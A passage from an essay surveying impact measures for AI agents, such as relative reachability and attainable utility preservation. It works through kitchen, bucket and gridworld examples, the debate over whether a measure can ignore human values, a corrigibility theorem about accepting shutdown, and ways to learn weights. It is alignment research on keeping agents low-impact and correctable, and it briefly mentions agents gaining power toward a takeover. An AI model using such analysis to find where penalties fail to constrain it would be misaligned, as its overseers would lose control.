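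The mathematics partly supports him. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove that if the agent can certainly get from one state to another and back within $k$ steps each way, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the best achievable values from the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

The largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference is at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of that. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the value used in SafeLife, moving a crate that the agent can put back in five steps changes each goal's value by at most about 14% of the maximum. AUP therefore gives easily reversible actions only a small penalty. But an action with a small penalty may still be irreversible, because AUP doesn't penalize an irreversible change that leaves the agent's prospects for every auxiliary goal the same.

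In later essays Turner separated two kinds of impact. Value impact depends on an agent's particular goals. He imagined robots that value only heaps of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned to obsidian, the robots would lose everything they cared about, while a human visitor would hardly mind. Objective impact matters to agents whatever their goals, as when an asteroid strikes the planet they live on. When a reader asked how to divide the two, Turner answered that natural events seem to matter either to very few possible agents or to nearly all of them.

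Testing against random goals can detect an asteroid strike, but there is no particular reason it would detect the breaking of an heirloom that matters to one family. Turner's defence therefore gives up on protecting the heirloom, or at least doesn't depend on it. This is consistent with how he later restated his case. He argued that unless an agent has an "evil" goal, its main incentive to hurt people is to become more able to achieve its own goal, so designers could penalise exactly that increase in ability. Such a penalty needs no information about human values and might prevent a takeover, but it would not stop a robot from breaking a vase.

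Michael Cohen, another participant in the discussion of Armstrong's essay, was more hopeful about ordinary objects. He argued that for most goals, it doesn't matter which particular atoms a thing is made of. If the agent destroys something and can make an equivalent, its ability to achieve a goal that requires the thing falls by roughly the effort of replacing it. Penalties would therefore be larger for things that are hard to replace, and for useful things, because more goals depend on them. AUP's penalties would then match people's judgments about which losses are serious, without any information about their preferences. This assumes that AUP works as intuition suggests, and Cohen said he was very unsure that it does.

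### Random goals in the kitchen

None of these papers applies random goals to the egg and the vase, but the calculation is short. Give each of the four states a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and ask how good a state the robot can reach if it has plenty of time. The expected value of the largest of $m$ such draws is

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

With both objects intact, the robot can reach all four states, so the expected best reward is 4/5. If it breaks either the egg or the vase, it can reach only two states, and the expected best reward falls to 2/3. The expected loss is 2/15 in both cases.

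The calculation may also help explain why five goals were enough in the crate world. Breaking the egg affects a random goal only if that goal's best state was one of the two lost, which happens half the time. With five independent goals, the chance that none is affected is 1 in 32. So a handful of random goals will usually be enough to detect a breakage, whatever breaks.

Arbitrary goals are much worse at measuring the size of a loss than at detecting one. A kitchen with ten breakable objects has 1,024 states, and breaking one object lowers the expected best reward by about 0.001, from 1024/1025 to 512/513. Breaking five lowers it by about 0.03 in total. Breaking the last one lowers it by 0.17, because by then the robot has few states left to choose from. Relative reachability has the opposite fault. It assigns half the maximum penalty to the first breakage and very little to later ones.

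Breaking the egg and breaking the vase have the same expected penalty because swapping the two objects throughout the model would change neither the kitchen nor the distribution of goals. This is true of any distribution with that symmetry, no matter how many goals the designer draws. A particular sample might give breaking the vase a higher penalty, but only by chance. The penalty can reliably separate the two objects only if they differ in their role in the modelled world or in the distribution of goals.

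Cohen's argument relies on how easily things can be replaced in the world. Suppose the robot can fetch a new egg from a shop in five steps, but can't get a new vase. Breaking the egg then causes only a delay, and the bound above limits how much that can matter to any goal. No such limit applies to breaking the vase. This is a success for arbitrary goals, since the robot has learned nothing about what people want. The heirloom is harder to protect. If the shop sells an identical vase and the model records only whether there is a whole vase in the room, the robot can smash the heirloom and replace it with only the delay of a short trip. If the model tracked each object individually, the robot would protect the heirloom, but it would also protect every egg.

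Armstrong had the same worry about random goals. Whether they protect something depends on whether the set includes goals sensitive to it. Turner answered that in realistic settings AUP would define goals over the agent's sensory inputs, so nobody would need to decide how finely to describe the world. But if the replacement vase looks the same as the heirloom on camera, goals defined over camera images won't distinguish the two.

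The other option is to change the goals. Suppose that nine out of ten later tasks need the vase and one needs the egg. The average loss is then 0.9 for breaking the vase and 0.1 for breaking the egg. At $\beta = 100$, a robot that would gain 50 points from an omelette gets a penalty of 10 for breaking the egg, so it cooks. If the vase is in the doorway and the robot would gain 50 points in the next room, the penalty for breaking the vase would be 90, so it stays where it is. No value of $\beta$ could produce both results under equal counting. In the value-difference form, changing the goals means choosing unequal weights $w_x$, which requires someone to know that the vase deserves nine times the weight of the egg.

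Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli similarly suggested that a designer could train an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and afterwards use those goals as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious task. They speculated that a small sample of "somewhat task-relevant" goals would be enough to make an agent conservative when it can observe only part of its world. This would be far easier for the designer than specifying values. But the goals would no longer be arbitrary, since the agent would have learned to handle vases only because someone wanted it to.

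### A theorem without particular goals

A more recent result appears to avoid the choice. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that a certain kind of AI assistant, whose motives include a version of AUP, would be corrigible, meaning roughly that it accepts shutdown and correction. The basic theorem covers one round of a game in which the assistant observes only part of the situation. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow it or shut the assistant down. It can also send the human a message.

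The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms. In order of weight, they are deference to the human, keeping the off-switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The low-impact term is the negative of

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\bar{u}_i(b) - \bar{u}_i(b')\big|$$

Here $b$ is the assistant's belief about the hidden state, expressed as probabilities, and $b'$ is its predicted belief after its move and the human's reply. Each $u_i$ is an auxiliary utility between 0 and 1, and $\bar{u}_i$ is its expected value under the belief in brackets. Nayebi gives examples, such as whether the off-switch works, but says that the proofs don't depend on a specific choice and that a diverse set of auxiliary utilities is enough for reversibility.

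The theorem shows that, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has a low-impact penalty of exactly 0. Within those constraints, it does its task as well as it can. Further theorems extend this result to many rounds and to assistants that have learned the five terms imperfectly, with a bound on the probability that something goes wrong.

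A penalty of 0 means that, according to the assistant's beliefs, the expected value of every $u_i$ on the list is the same before and after the move. The penalty doesn't cover anything off the list, so if the only auxiliary utility is whether the off-switch works, the assistant can break the vase with a penalty of 0. Even utilities on the list may change, because the assistant's beliefs may be wrong and a loss in some possible states can cancel a gain in others. The formula also compares how good the state is now, whereas the original AUP compares how well the agent could still do later. A penalty of 0 therefore doesn't imply that the assistant can undo its action unless someone has built that requirement into the utilities.

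The proof also assumes that the assistant has a choice with zero penalty. It compares an assistant that sometimes incurs a penalty with one that always picks the truthful message with the least impact, and assumes that the second assistant's penalty is 0. In the kitchen, that assumption conflicts with a diverse list. If one of the utilities is "the egg is whole", an approved omelette changes it, and the penalty is above 0. The reward for the task can't make up for this, because the theorem requires a weight on low impact so large that avoiding even the smallest possible penalty outweighs any task reward. The result is close to the hard constraint under which the cook never makes an omelette. A designer could leave eggs off the list and keep vases on it, but only by knowing which of the two people care about. The theorem therefore holds for any list that meets its assumptions, but the designer's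 choice of list determines what is protected.

### Tuning the weight while the agent works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May, change AUP in a different way. They keep the sum of absolute differences but replace the $Q_i$ with any functions that give an action a score, such as ratings from smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The comparison is with a baseline action that the designer chooses for each state, which may be doing nothing or may be whichever action is least harmful on some known metric. They drop the division by scale, because they no longer fix the weight in advance. After each step $t$, the weight changes according to

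$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is a loss between 0 and 1 that says how bad the outcome was, $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a full loss raises $\beta$ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one failure.

This removes the need to search for a workable $\beta$. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the baseline action never causes a loss, and that every other available action has a penalty above 0. In the basic version, the controller must also observe the loss exactly after each step, but a weaker bound still holds with some noise and delay.

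The measure is no longer neutral, since someone has to define the loss and choose what the scores assess. The calibration also adjusts only the overall weight. Suppose the designer keeps random goals as the scores and sets the loss to 1 for a broken heirloom and 0 for a broken egg. Each broken heirloom then makes the robot more reluctant to break anything, including eggs. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. It is similarly weak at protecting irreplaceable things, because the controller responds only after the robot has broken one.

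## The case that a useful measure must know what people care about

If a robot smashes a vase and buys another of the same make, it has undone the damage only if the new vase counts as the same as the old one. Under relative reachability and AUP, whoever draws up the list of states or goals decides whether it does. Critics of neutral measures think nobody can draw up a sensible list without knowing what people care about. If they are right, the measure already depends on values when the list is drawn up, before any lost options are counted.

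### The bucket by the pool

Armstrong makes the point with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool and has a bucket of water in front of it. The fastest way across is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket in. Can the robot undo the kick if the water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool?

Suppose a robot kicks a bucket of water into a pool. The kick is physically the same whatever the water was for, but whether the robot can undo it depends on what people care about. If they only want roughly a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If somebody had carefully balanced the salts for an industrial process, the robot could restore the balance only with a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath that somebody's adored husband took before he died, the exact molecules may matter, and no amount of work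 will bring them back.

The unreachability formula can give a score for each case. Suppose again that each step of delay shrinks reachability by a factor of 0.9, that refilling the bucket takes two steps, and that restoring the salts takes forty. The kick then scores $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ if any bucketful will do, about 0.99 if the salts have to match, and 1 if the molecules have to match. The formula can't determine which score is right, because the designer has to define the states before applying it.

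Armstrong says that almost everything anyone does is irreversible in the literal sense. People call an action reversible when they can get back to a state so similar to the original that they don't care about the difference. A machine can't apply that standard without some estimate of what people care about.

Turner objected that the robot doesn't need to settle the question. Kicking the bucket would change its prospects for most auxiliary goals, so an AUP agent would walk around it, and leaving a bucket alone carries no real risk. Armstrong granted this for the pool, but in a note added to his essay he explained why "avoid the bucket anyway" fails as a general policy. Almost any action causes a large, irreparable loss for some conceivable goal, so a robot that avoids all such losses does nothing at all. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket, because nobody cares about the water and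 the kick is useful. Whether a kick is forbidden, allowed or required depends only on human preferences.

The argument that avoiding the bucket leads to doing nothing holds for a hard ban that covers every conceivable goal, but not for a penalty of limited size. Krakovna pointed this out in the comments, using the example of a fire at the other end of the pool. If the designer gives the penalty a low weight, the robot will kick the bucket over to get to the fire. Armstrong agreed. But the same weight applies to every bucket, so if both kicks have the same penalty, no single weight $\beta$ lets the robot kick ordinary pool water out of its way and still spare the widow's keepsake, just as none could separate the egg from the heirloom in the doorway.

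Krakovna thought the talk of molecules had distracted from the core of the objection, so she restated it without them. If AUP uses information about human preferences to choose its auxiliary goals, it isn't neutral, and she expected Turner and Armstrong would then agree. If it doesn't use that information, it can't distinguish a bucket with sentimental value from a worthless one, so it may give the same penalty for kicking either one. Turner called this a cogent summary, but he thought there was a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure should do.

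Part of the restatement can be proved. A neutral measure takes only states, actions and transition probabilities as inputs, so if the model describes the two buckets identically, they get the same score whatever formula the designer uses. This proof doesn't cover a model detailed enough to include the widow, where the two kicks would lead to different states because she grieves over the water in only one of them. A neutral measure could detect that difference, but it would not give her grief any special weight. Under equal counting, a change in her mood matters only as much as the number of states the modeller happened to give it, and cheering her up could close off as many states as upsetting her.

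On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said she accepted the general conclusion but wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. The host, Daniel Filan, offered two other cases. In one, a butterfly flaps its wings, and a year later all the weather on Earth is different. In the other, someone deliberately steers a hurricane into an important city. Both events change the world enormously, but only the second should count as a side effect. Filan asked what distinguishes them, other than that people care about one of them.

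### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued more broadly in a March 2019 newsletter that it is hard for an impact measure, the general name for penalties such as relative reachability and AUP, to be objective, safe and useful all at once. He wanted a measure to be objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values, safe, meaning that it rules out every catastrophic plan, and useful, meaning that an AI system under the penalty can still do worthwhile things. He thought researchers were plainly aiming for the first two and had said little about the third. Another participant quoted the passage in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started to collect criticisms, and Shah confirmed that it was the best summary of his position.

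Shah also made the earlier complaint about Turner's list of desirable properties, that a penalty heavy enough to stop the agent altogether satisfies most of them. In his example, the agent can earn at most 1 from its task, always earns 0 if it does nothing, and receives a penalty of 2 for doing anything else. Even a perfect performance earns $1 - 2 = -1$, so the agent provably does nothing. Shah thought this penalty met every item on the list except "natural kind", the requirement that the measure correspond to some natural concept. Two other items require the penalty to grow with the scale and the irreversibility of an effect. He admitted that one could dispute these, but counted them as satisfied because this agent would never choose the larger or less reversible effect. In a later exchange he lowered the penalty to 1.01, which still stops the agent.

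Turner replied that the constant penalty for departing from inaction fails because "natural kind" is on the list. Shah wasn't convinced, since people disagree about what is natural. His gut feeling, which he told Turner not to take too seriously, was that the constant penalty was more natural than AUP, which penalises an agent for becoming either more or less capable. Nobody disputes that the constant penalty is useless, but nothing on the list ruled it out for that reason. Turner said he was thinking of adding an item.

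His other replies are stronger. He said that nobody had found a goal that AUP prevents an agent from achieving. AUP does prevent some methods, but this rules out a goal only if the goal has no low-impact method. Shah's counterexample was designing a robot to care for elderly people. Shah suspected that an AUP agent either couldn't do this with low impact or, if it could, would also be able to carry out some catastrophic plan. For instance, the design might help people work out how to build a dangerous AI system. Shah offered this as a weak claim and didn't work it out in detail.

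Turner also asked for an example of a terrible outcome with little objective impact, and said he had yet to see one. Another participant described a world that AI systems change faster and faster, until people have to rely on those systems for everything and can no longer choose where they are going. No single action in this story stands out as large. An AI system that helped people through such a period would also change a great deal, so it is hard to say how the bad version has more objective impact than the good one. Turner answered that a low-impact agent could push the world only a limited distance in any direction, which might at least slow the process. That seems right for one agent, but Turner himself said that for many agents, a good measure would also have to ensure that their combined effect doesn't exceed the sum of their separate allowances.

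A third exchange was about what "objective" means. AUP takes no information about values as input, but Turner expected it to respond to them indirectly. If people dislike what the agent is about to do, they are more likely to switch it off, which changes its prospects for nearly every auxiliary goal, so the agent is penalized for doing things people would object to. Shah replied that the more AUP relies on this, the less objective it is. Turner answered that it still needs no value learning. Both can be right, because a measure that doesn't take values as input can still give scores that depend on them when the people who hold those values are part of the world it measures. Shah's three requirements are in much less tension if "objective" only means that values aren't an input. Still, this indirect effect protects only what people notice and would act on, so it wouldn't save the widow's bucket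 if she came back a week later.

In one comment, Shah stated the claim as a flat impossibility, but immediately added that he hadn't proved it or given an argument strong enough that everyone should believe it. Turner warned that "it can't be done" is easy to confuse with "I don't see how to do it". Shah then settled on a milder position, that anyone who proposes an impact measure should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. Krakovna said on AXRP that she pretty much agreed with Shah, and that a measure both neutral and useful is "probably not possible". The claim remains a conjecture supported by examples. The short proof about the buckets doesn't prove it, because a spilled bucket isn't a catastrophe and Shah's second requirement covers only catastrophes.

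Wei Dai, another contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, argued that even if Turner's narrower aim succeeds, an AI system that is safe only because AUP blocks catastrophes may still do plenty of lesser damage. Nobody could therefore safely use it to invent a better widget or to help one person get ahead. It would suit only work on reducing the largest risks, where some damage might be worth accepting.

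### The same kitchen in twenty states

The bucket argument compares losses that matter differently to people. A second argument, which doesn't rely on sentimental value, starts from the fact that somebody has to decide how finely to describe the world, and the score depends on that decision.

In the four-state kitchen, breaking the egg and breaking the vase each score 0.5 for relative reachability. Now suppose the model also records which of nine positions on the counter a whole egg is in, and the robot can move the egg freely between them. The model records no position for a broken egg, so the egg has ten possible conditions. The vase still has two, which makes 20 states. If the robot breaks the egg, it can reach only the two states in which the egg is broken, so it loses 18 of the 20 and scores 0.9. If it breaks the vase, it loses ten and still scores 0.5.

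The modeller could just as well ignore the egg's position and record nine possible shapes of the mess on the counter. Or the model could leave out the egg's condition, so that states with a whole egg merge with those with a broken one.

| What the model records | States | Score for breaking the egg | Score for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each object whole or broken | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with nine positions for a whole egg | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
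| The same, with nine shapes for a broken egg | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Only whether the vase is whole | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The egg's score ranges from 0 to 0.9 depending on the model, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. The choice of model also changes what the robot does. If an omelette is worth 50 points and $\beta$ is 60, the robot in the four-state model loses 30 points for breaking the egg, so it makes the omelette. In the model with nine positions it loses 54 points, more than the omelette is worth, so it doesn't.

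Counting the 20 states equally gives the original four unequal weights. Because the whole egg has nine positions, each of the two original states with a whole egg gets a weight of 9/20, and each of the two with a broken egg gets 1/20. A designer who wanted to protect the vase could weight it more heavily in the same way, by giving nine positions to the vase instead. Equal weights are therefore neutral only relative to a description of the states, and whoever chooses the description also chooses the weights, perhaps without noticing.

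Neither of the obvious repairs helps, because both still score the egg's loss above the vase's. Taking a logarithm of the share of surviving states, which stopped later breakages from counting for less, gives $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 units, for the egg and 1 for the vase. Drawing a random reward for every state, as in the small AUP experiments, gives an expected loss of about 0.29 for the egg and 0.04 for the vase.

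Extra detail causes trouble when it belongs to only one condition of an object, like the egg's positions, or when the robot can't help changing it for good. Other details are harmless. If the model also records whether the kitchen light is on, and the robot can always work the switch, the number of states doubles before and after every breakage, so the scores stay the same. But suppose that crossing the kitchen permanently alters five yes-or-no facts about the air, which would have stayed as they were if the robot had done nothing. Each change halves the number of reachable states, so the robot scores about 0.97 just for walking. Breaking the vase on the way raises the score to about 0.98. At a $\beta$ of 10, the extra penalty is about 0.16 of a point, so a robot that saves a whole point by going through the vase will do so.

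This is close to Krakovna's main worry in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. She expected things nobody cares about, such as heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules, to dominate a neutral measure in the real world, with most random goals rewarding particular arrangements of air. Filan added that the heat from a computer is enough to change later weather, which leads people to do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. Any plan that involves a computer doing something important therefore changes the world a great deal in physical terms. He didn't see how a measure could work without a description very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is, though he called this an impression rather than a belief.

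One could tell the agent to ignore effects that nobody can predict, which is roughly what people do when they assign responsibility. Krakovna objected that the agent might then have a reason to cause such effects on purpose. It worried her less that every action, including doing nothing, leads to a different set of exact states. A goal such as having a vase in the room still makes sense in all of them, and breaking the vase always makes that goal harder to achieve. But somebody has to choose which goals of this kind to count.

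A participant who writes as Vaniver took a more positive lesson from relative reachability. It showed him how much a model's ontology, its basic set of categories, has to reflect people's values before any statistic over states means anything. He suggested that designers could perhaps teach a machine about values by asking people how different two situations are, instead of which is better, but he doubted that this would remove the main obstacles.

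### Looking for a neutral notion of "the same state"

Counting shared properties can't give defenders of neutral measures one correct description of the world that depends on the facts and not on human concerns. They could accept all this arithmetic and still hope for such a description, but Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that if every possible grouping of things counts as a property, any two different things have equally many properties in common. The four states of the kitchen can form 16 groups, including the empty one, and any two of the states appear together in four of them. By that standard, a kitchen with a broken egg is no more like the original kitchen than one with everything broken. To say that two states are similar, one has to decide which properties matter.

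Donald Hobson, commenting on Armstrong's essay, proposed choosing the properties that help with prediction. If someone shakes a box of sand, the sand's total mass and the speed of the shaking are very useful for predicting what the sand will do next. A number computed by scrambling the digits of one atom's position is just as much a fact about the box, but it is almost useless for prediction. In Hobson's sketch, the robot has an hour to act and another hour in which it could reverse what it did. An action is reversible if some second action would bring every property that is good for prediction close to the value it would have had if the robot had done nothing.

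This works surprisingly well on the industrial bucket. Suppose somebody will later pour the water into a nuclear reactor, which will explode if the salts aren't quite right. The level of radiation in the air is a good predictive quantity, so the robot has to leave the bucket alone. If the water is going into the pool anyway, the robot may kick the bucket. Hobson then suggested the simpler test of whether an action predictably affects large amounts of energy. Under this test, a robot could shuffle an already shuffled pack of cards, or disturb the air in ways that are as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, but it couldn't twitch its elbow in a way it had calculated would cause a hurricane. The test separates Filan's butterfly from his hurricane without referring to what people want.

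Armstrong answered that human ideas of "similar enough" don't match physical similarity. Purple alcohol is physically very different from the water, but it is a fine replacement for somebody who needs any liquid at all. For the widow, every replacement is a loss, but no large later event depends on it, so Hobson's test does not protect her bucket. The energy version also protects heirlooms poorly. Bringing a litre of water to the boil takes more than 300,000 joules, while a one-kilogram vase that falls a metre releases about ten. A robot that avoided large effects on energy would therefore be far more careful about boiling the water than about dropping the vase. Hobson said he would not be surprised if something along these lines worked, or if nothing did.

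Physics has a similar but more rigorous argument than the prediction version. A macrostate is a coarse description, such as a temperature and a pressure, that covers a huge number of exact arrangements of particles. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue that macrostates are objective and also reflect what observers don't know. Their procedure starts with a chosen set of observable quantities and divides the possible arrangements into finer and finer groups, until the system's current group contains all the information needed to predict its next one. The resulting division is unique and gives the best possible statistical predictions of the chosen quantities. The system's dynamics determine everything about the division except which quantities to start from.

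In the kitchen example, the dispute is entirely about that exception. If the starting quantity is whether the egg is whole, and the robot can break it equally easily anywhere on the counter, the nine positions merge into one and the egg's score returns to 0.5. If the starting quantity is the egg's position, all nine stay separate and the score is 0.9. If it is whether the room contains a whole vase, the heirloom and its replacement always belong to the same macrostate. So Shalizi and Moore greatly reduce the modeller's freedom, but the modeller must still choose what to track, and people normally make that choice according to what they care about.

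Other work tries to match descriptions with each other instead of finding a single best one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has a utility function $U$ over the states of an old model and then adopts a new model. It proposes a map $\phi$ from each new state to probabilities over old states. The agent can then keep using its old goals in the form $U \circ \phi$, which translates the new state and then looks up its value. The map should depend on how the two models behave, not on the names of their states, and it should make their predictions about sensory data agree as closely as possible.

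Suppose that a robot begins with the four-state kitchen and later learns about the nine positions. A good map sends all nine to the old state "whole egg". Random goals drawn in the old model then assign the same reward to every position, so breaking the egg still has the same expected penalty as breaking the vase. Such a map keeps scores from drifting when the robot learns more, but it doesn't justify starting with the four-state model. A robot that started with 20 states would keep its lopsided scores in the same way.

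*Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but use different internal concepts. It gives conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its concepts are a function of the other's, and the theorems still apply when those conditions hold only approximately. The paper also cites evidence that concepts converge in practice, including people's ability to understand each other's words and researchers' ability to merge parts of separately trained neural networks. If eggs and vases meet the conditions, a robot and its owner will probably mean nearly the same thing by "egg", without anyone having taught the robot any values. That would rule out many of the stranger descriptions. But two agents can agree on what an egg is and still disagree about whether each position of the egg counts as a separate state, or whether having belonged to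 someone's grandmother makes a vase different from an otherwise identical one.

Turner's goals over sensory inputs would take the starting quantities from whatever the agent observes. He denied that different arrangements of air would by themselves change such an agent's behaviour, and he gave an example in which this approach does better than counting states. An agent can either let part of a wall turn yellow, with paint it can't remove in any reasonable time, or devastate its surroundings. Relative reachability may rate the paint as worse, because the paint puts every state with a clean wall out of reach, while the agent could still choose devastation later. The paint hardly affects the agent's ability to achieve goals that reward various colours of pixel, since the agent can look at another part of the room.

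The agent's sensors now determine which states count as different, as the list of states did before. With a camera that shows where the egg is, the agent can again distinguish the nine positions, but if the camera can't make out an egg, the egg's conditions are merged. Krakovna saw some promise in coarse senses, because an agent that can't perceive air molecules will treat all their arrangements as the same, as people do. But poisonous gas can also be hard to perceive, and people care about it very much, so whoever fits the robot with a gas detector has made a judgement about what matters.

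A measure can also miss changes that don't affect the agent's observations. A participant in the discussion of AUP imagined an agent that is playing Go online against a friend and secretly replaces the friend with a simple program, while the screen still shows the friend's name. The agent can no longer beat the friend, but its measured ability to achieve a goal defined over the later screens doesn't fall. Turner replied that such a goal never depended on who the opponent was, with or without the swap. That is correct, so anyone who cares about the difference has to include a goal that depends on the opponent's identity.

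In *Reframing Impact*, Turner argued that impact should not be defined by changes in the world's state. Jumbling up distant stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously but affect nobody. A $20,000 bonus feels equally important to people whatever they think the physical world is made of. He concluded that impact happens to agents, and that an event has a large impact on someone if it greatly changes their ability to get what they want.

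On this theory the widow's loss is large and the loss of ordinary pool water is close to nothing, as Armstrong also concluded. Turner could hold this view and still defend a neutral penalty because, in a distinction Shah drew, the theory refers to what people actually want, while AUP is a method for designers who don't know what that is and use other goals as a stand-in. The dispute is then about how good the stand-in is. Turner conceded in a note that the description of the world has to be able to represent what the person cares about and can't be ridiculous, such as one that puts everything into a single state. Krakovna had reached a similar condition. She worked out that AUP's scores can stay the same under different descriptions, provided that each description separates any two situations that differ in value to people and that the goals ignore distinctions that don't matter to people.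 A designer with no information about values can't check whether either condition holds.

Cohen suggested getting the description from behaviour. One could look for a set of high-level features such that existing agents "like us" seem to be optimising simple functions of them, and then penalise irreversible changes in those features. People keep eggs whole until they want to eat them and walk round vases, but they never arrange individual air molecules, so the features would probably include eggs and vases but not the air. They might even include the heirloom, since its owners dust it and keep it on a high shelf. Of all the replies, this one seems the most likely to produce a description that people would recognise. But it gives up neutrality, because someone must first decide whose behaviour to study, and studying ants, which also optimise, would produce a different list of features.

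## Where the weights could come from

Using unequal weights requires deciding what to weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the equal weight $1/|S|$ in relative reachability with a separate weight $w_s$ for each state $s$. Without discounting, the score is then the total weight of the states lost.

Suppose the people who use the kitchen care about the vase but not the egg. A designer might give the two states with a whole vase a combined weight of 0.9 and the two with a broken vase a combined weight of 0.1. Since the egg makes no difference, the designer splits each weight evenly between its two states.

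| State | Weight | Lost if the egg breaks? | Lost if the vase breaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the egg broken | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| Only the vase broken | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Both broken | 0.05 | No | No |

Breaking the vase now scores 0.9, but breaking the egg still scores 0.5, as it did under equal counting, even though nobody cares about the egg. This is because the sum counts "whole vase, whole egg" and "whole vase, broken egg" as separate options to lose, while someone indifferent to eggs would be content with either.

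Weights on goals avoid this, because several states can satisfy the same goal. Suppose "the vase is whole" has weight 0.9 and "the egg is whole" has weight 0, and each goal has a value of 1 as long as the robot can still reach a state that satisfies it. Breaking the egg then scores 0 and breaking the vase scores 0.9. Merging the states that differ only in the egg gives the same two scores. So a designer has to express indifference by weighting goals or merging states, not by spreading weight evenly over states.

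State weights can produce the same scores, but only with a trick. If all the weight is on states with a broken egg, breaking the egg incurs no penalty, since the robot can reach those states before and after. The same weights would penalise the robot for sealing the egg in a safe that nobody can open, because nobody could then break it.

With the goal weights, the robot cooks the omelette at any $\beta$, however many eggs it takes, so the designer can set $\beta$ high enough to protect the vase. Under equal counting, five eggs were enough to rule out any $\beta$ that would both protect the vase and let the robot cook.

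Somebody still has to supply the weights, such as the 0.9 and the 0. Krakovna has argued that a measure should be judged by whether it is easier to design than a machine that learns human values in general, and that neutrality doesn't matter much in itself. Researchers have proposed several sources of weights that might pass this test.

### Comparing losses

Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, for instance by having people compare pairs of outcomes. The usual statistical model of such choices gives the probability that a person calls losing $A$ worse than losing $B$ as

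$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_A - w_B)}}$$

If people say that losing the vase is worse than losing the egg nine times out of ten, the vase's weight exceeds the egg's by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The answers determine only this difference, so weights of 102.2 and 100 fit them as well as 2.2 and 0 do. But with the larger weights and $\beta = 10$, the robot's penalty for losing an egg would be 1,000 points, and it would never cook. To fix the zero point, the designer also has to ask people to compare losing the egg with losing nothing.

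Krakovna and colleagues used only equal weights in their experiments, so the results provide no evidence on how well learned weights would work. They were also unsure how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects in general. They expected this to depend on how varied the supervised situations were and how well the agent generalised from them, both of which are hard to measure. A built-in penalty, perhaps combined with feedback, seemed more robust to them.

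In some later work, the agent learns the penalty directly. Lindner and colleagues, in their survey of impact penalties, describe a method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein in which the agent learns a separate reward function for negative side effects. It then does as well as it can by that function while staying close to the best policy for its task. Having to stay close to that policy limits how much the learned weights can change the agent's behaviour. If the designer lets a robot give up 1 point of task reward, it will walk round a vase when the detour loses no more than that. But it will smash an heirloom in a doorway if sparing it would lose 50 points, even if it has learned exactly how much the heirloom matters.

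*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model contains no penalty for dirty rugs. The paper combines learning from user feedback with changes to the agent's surroundings. Changing the surroundings may well be better for a single known heirloom, since its owner can move it to another room without telling the robot what it is worth.

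### Evidence in the starting state

Giving feedback takes people's time, and a robot can get some of the same information from a room where people already live. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot usually arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, somebody has probably been taking care not to break it.

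Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), makes this precise. It describes each state by a list of features $f(s)$, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that a person called Alice has a reward of $\theta^T f(s)$. The entries of $\theta$ are the weights. Alice has acted for $T$ steps before the robot arrives. She tends to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, so that the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a;\theta)}$, where $Q$ is the reward she can expect after that action. The robot sees only the final state $s_0$. For each candidate $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended there:

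$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the $\theta$ that makes $s_0$ most probable, allowing for a prior that favours small weights, and adds the result to the reward for its own task.

This can be strong evidence, as an invented example shows. If Alice didn't care about the vase and had an even chance of knocking it over each time she crossed the room, it would survive ten crossings with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If she cared a great deal, it would nearly always survive. An undamaged carpet is much less informative, since it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

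Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with relative reachability and with an agent that had no penalty, in small gridworlds.

| World | Desired behaviour | No penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the room | Walk round the vase | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train | Avoid the vase and the moving train | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples | Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Passes |
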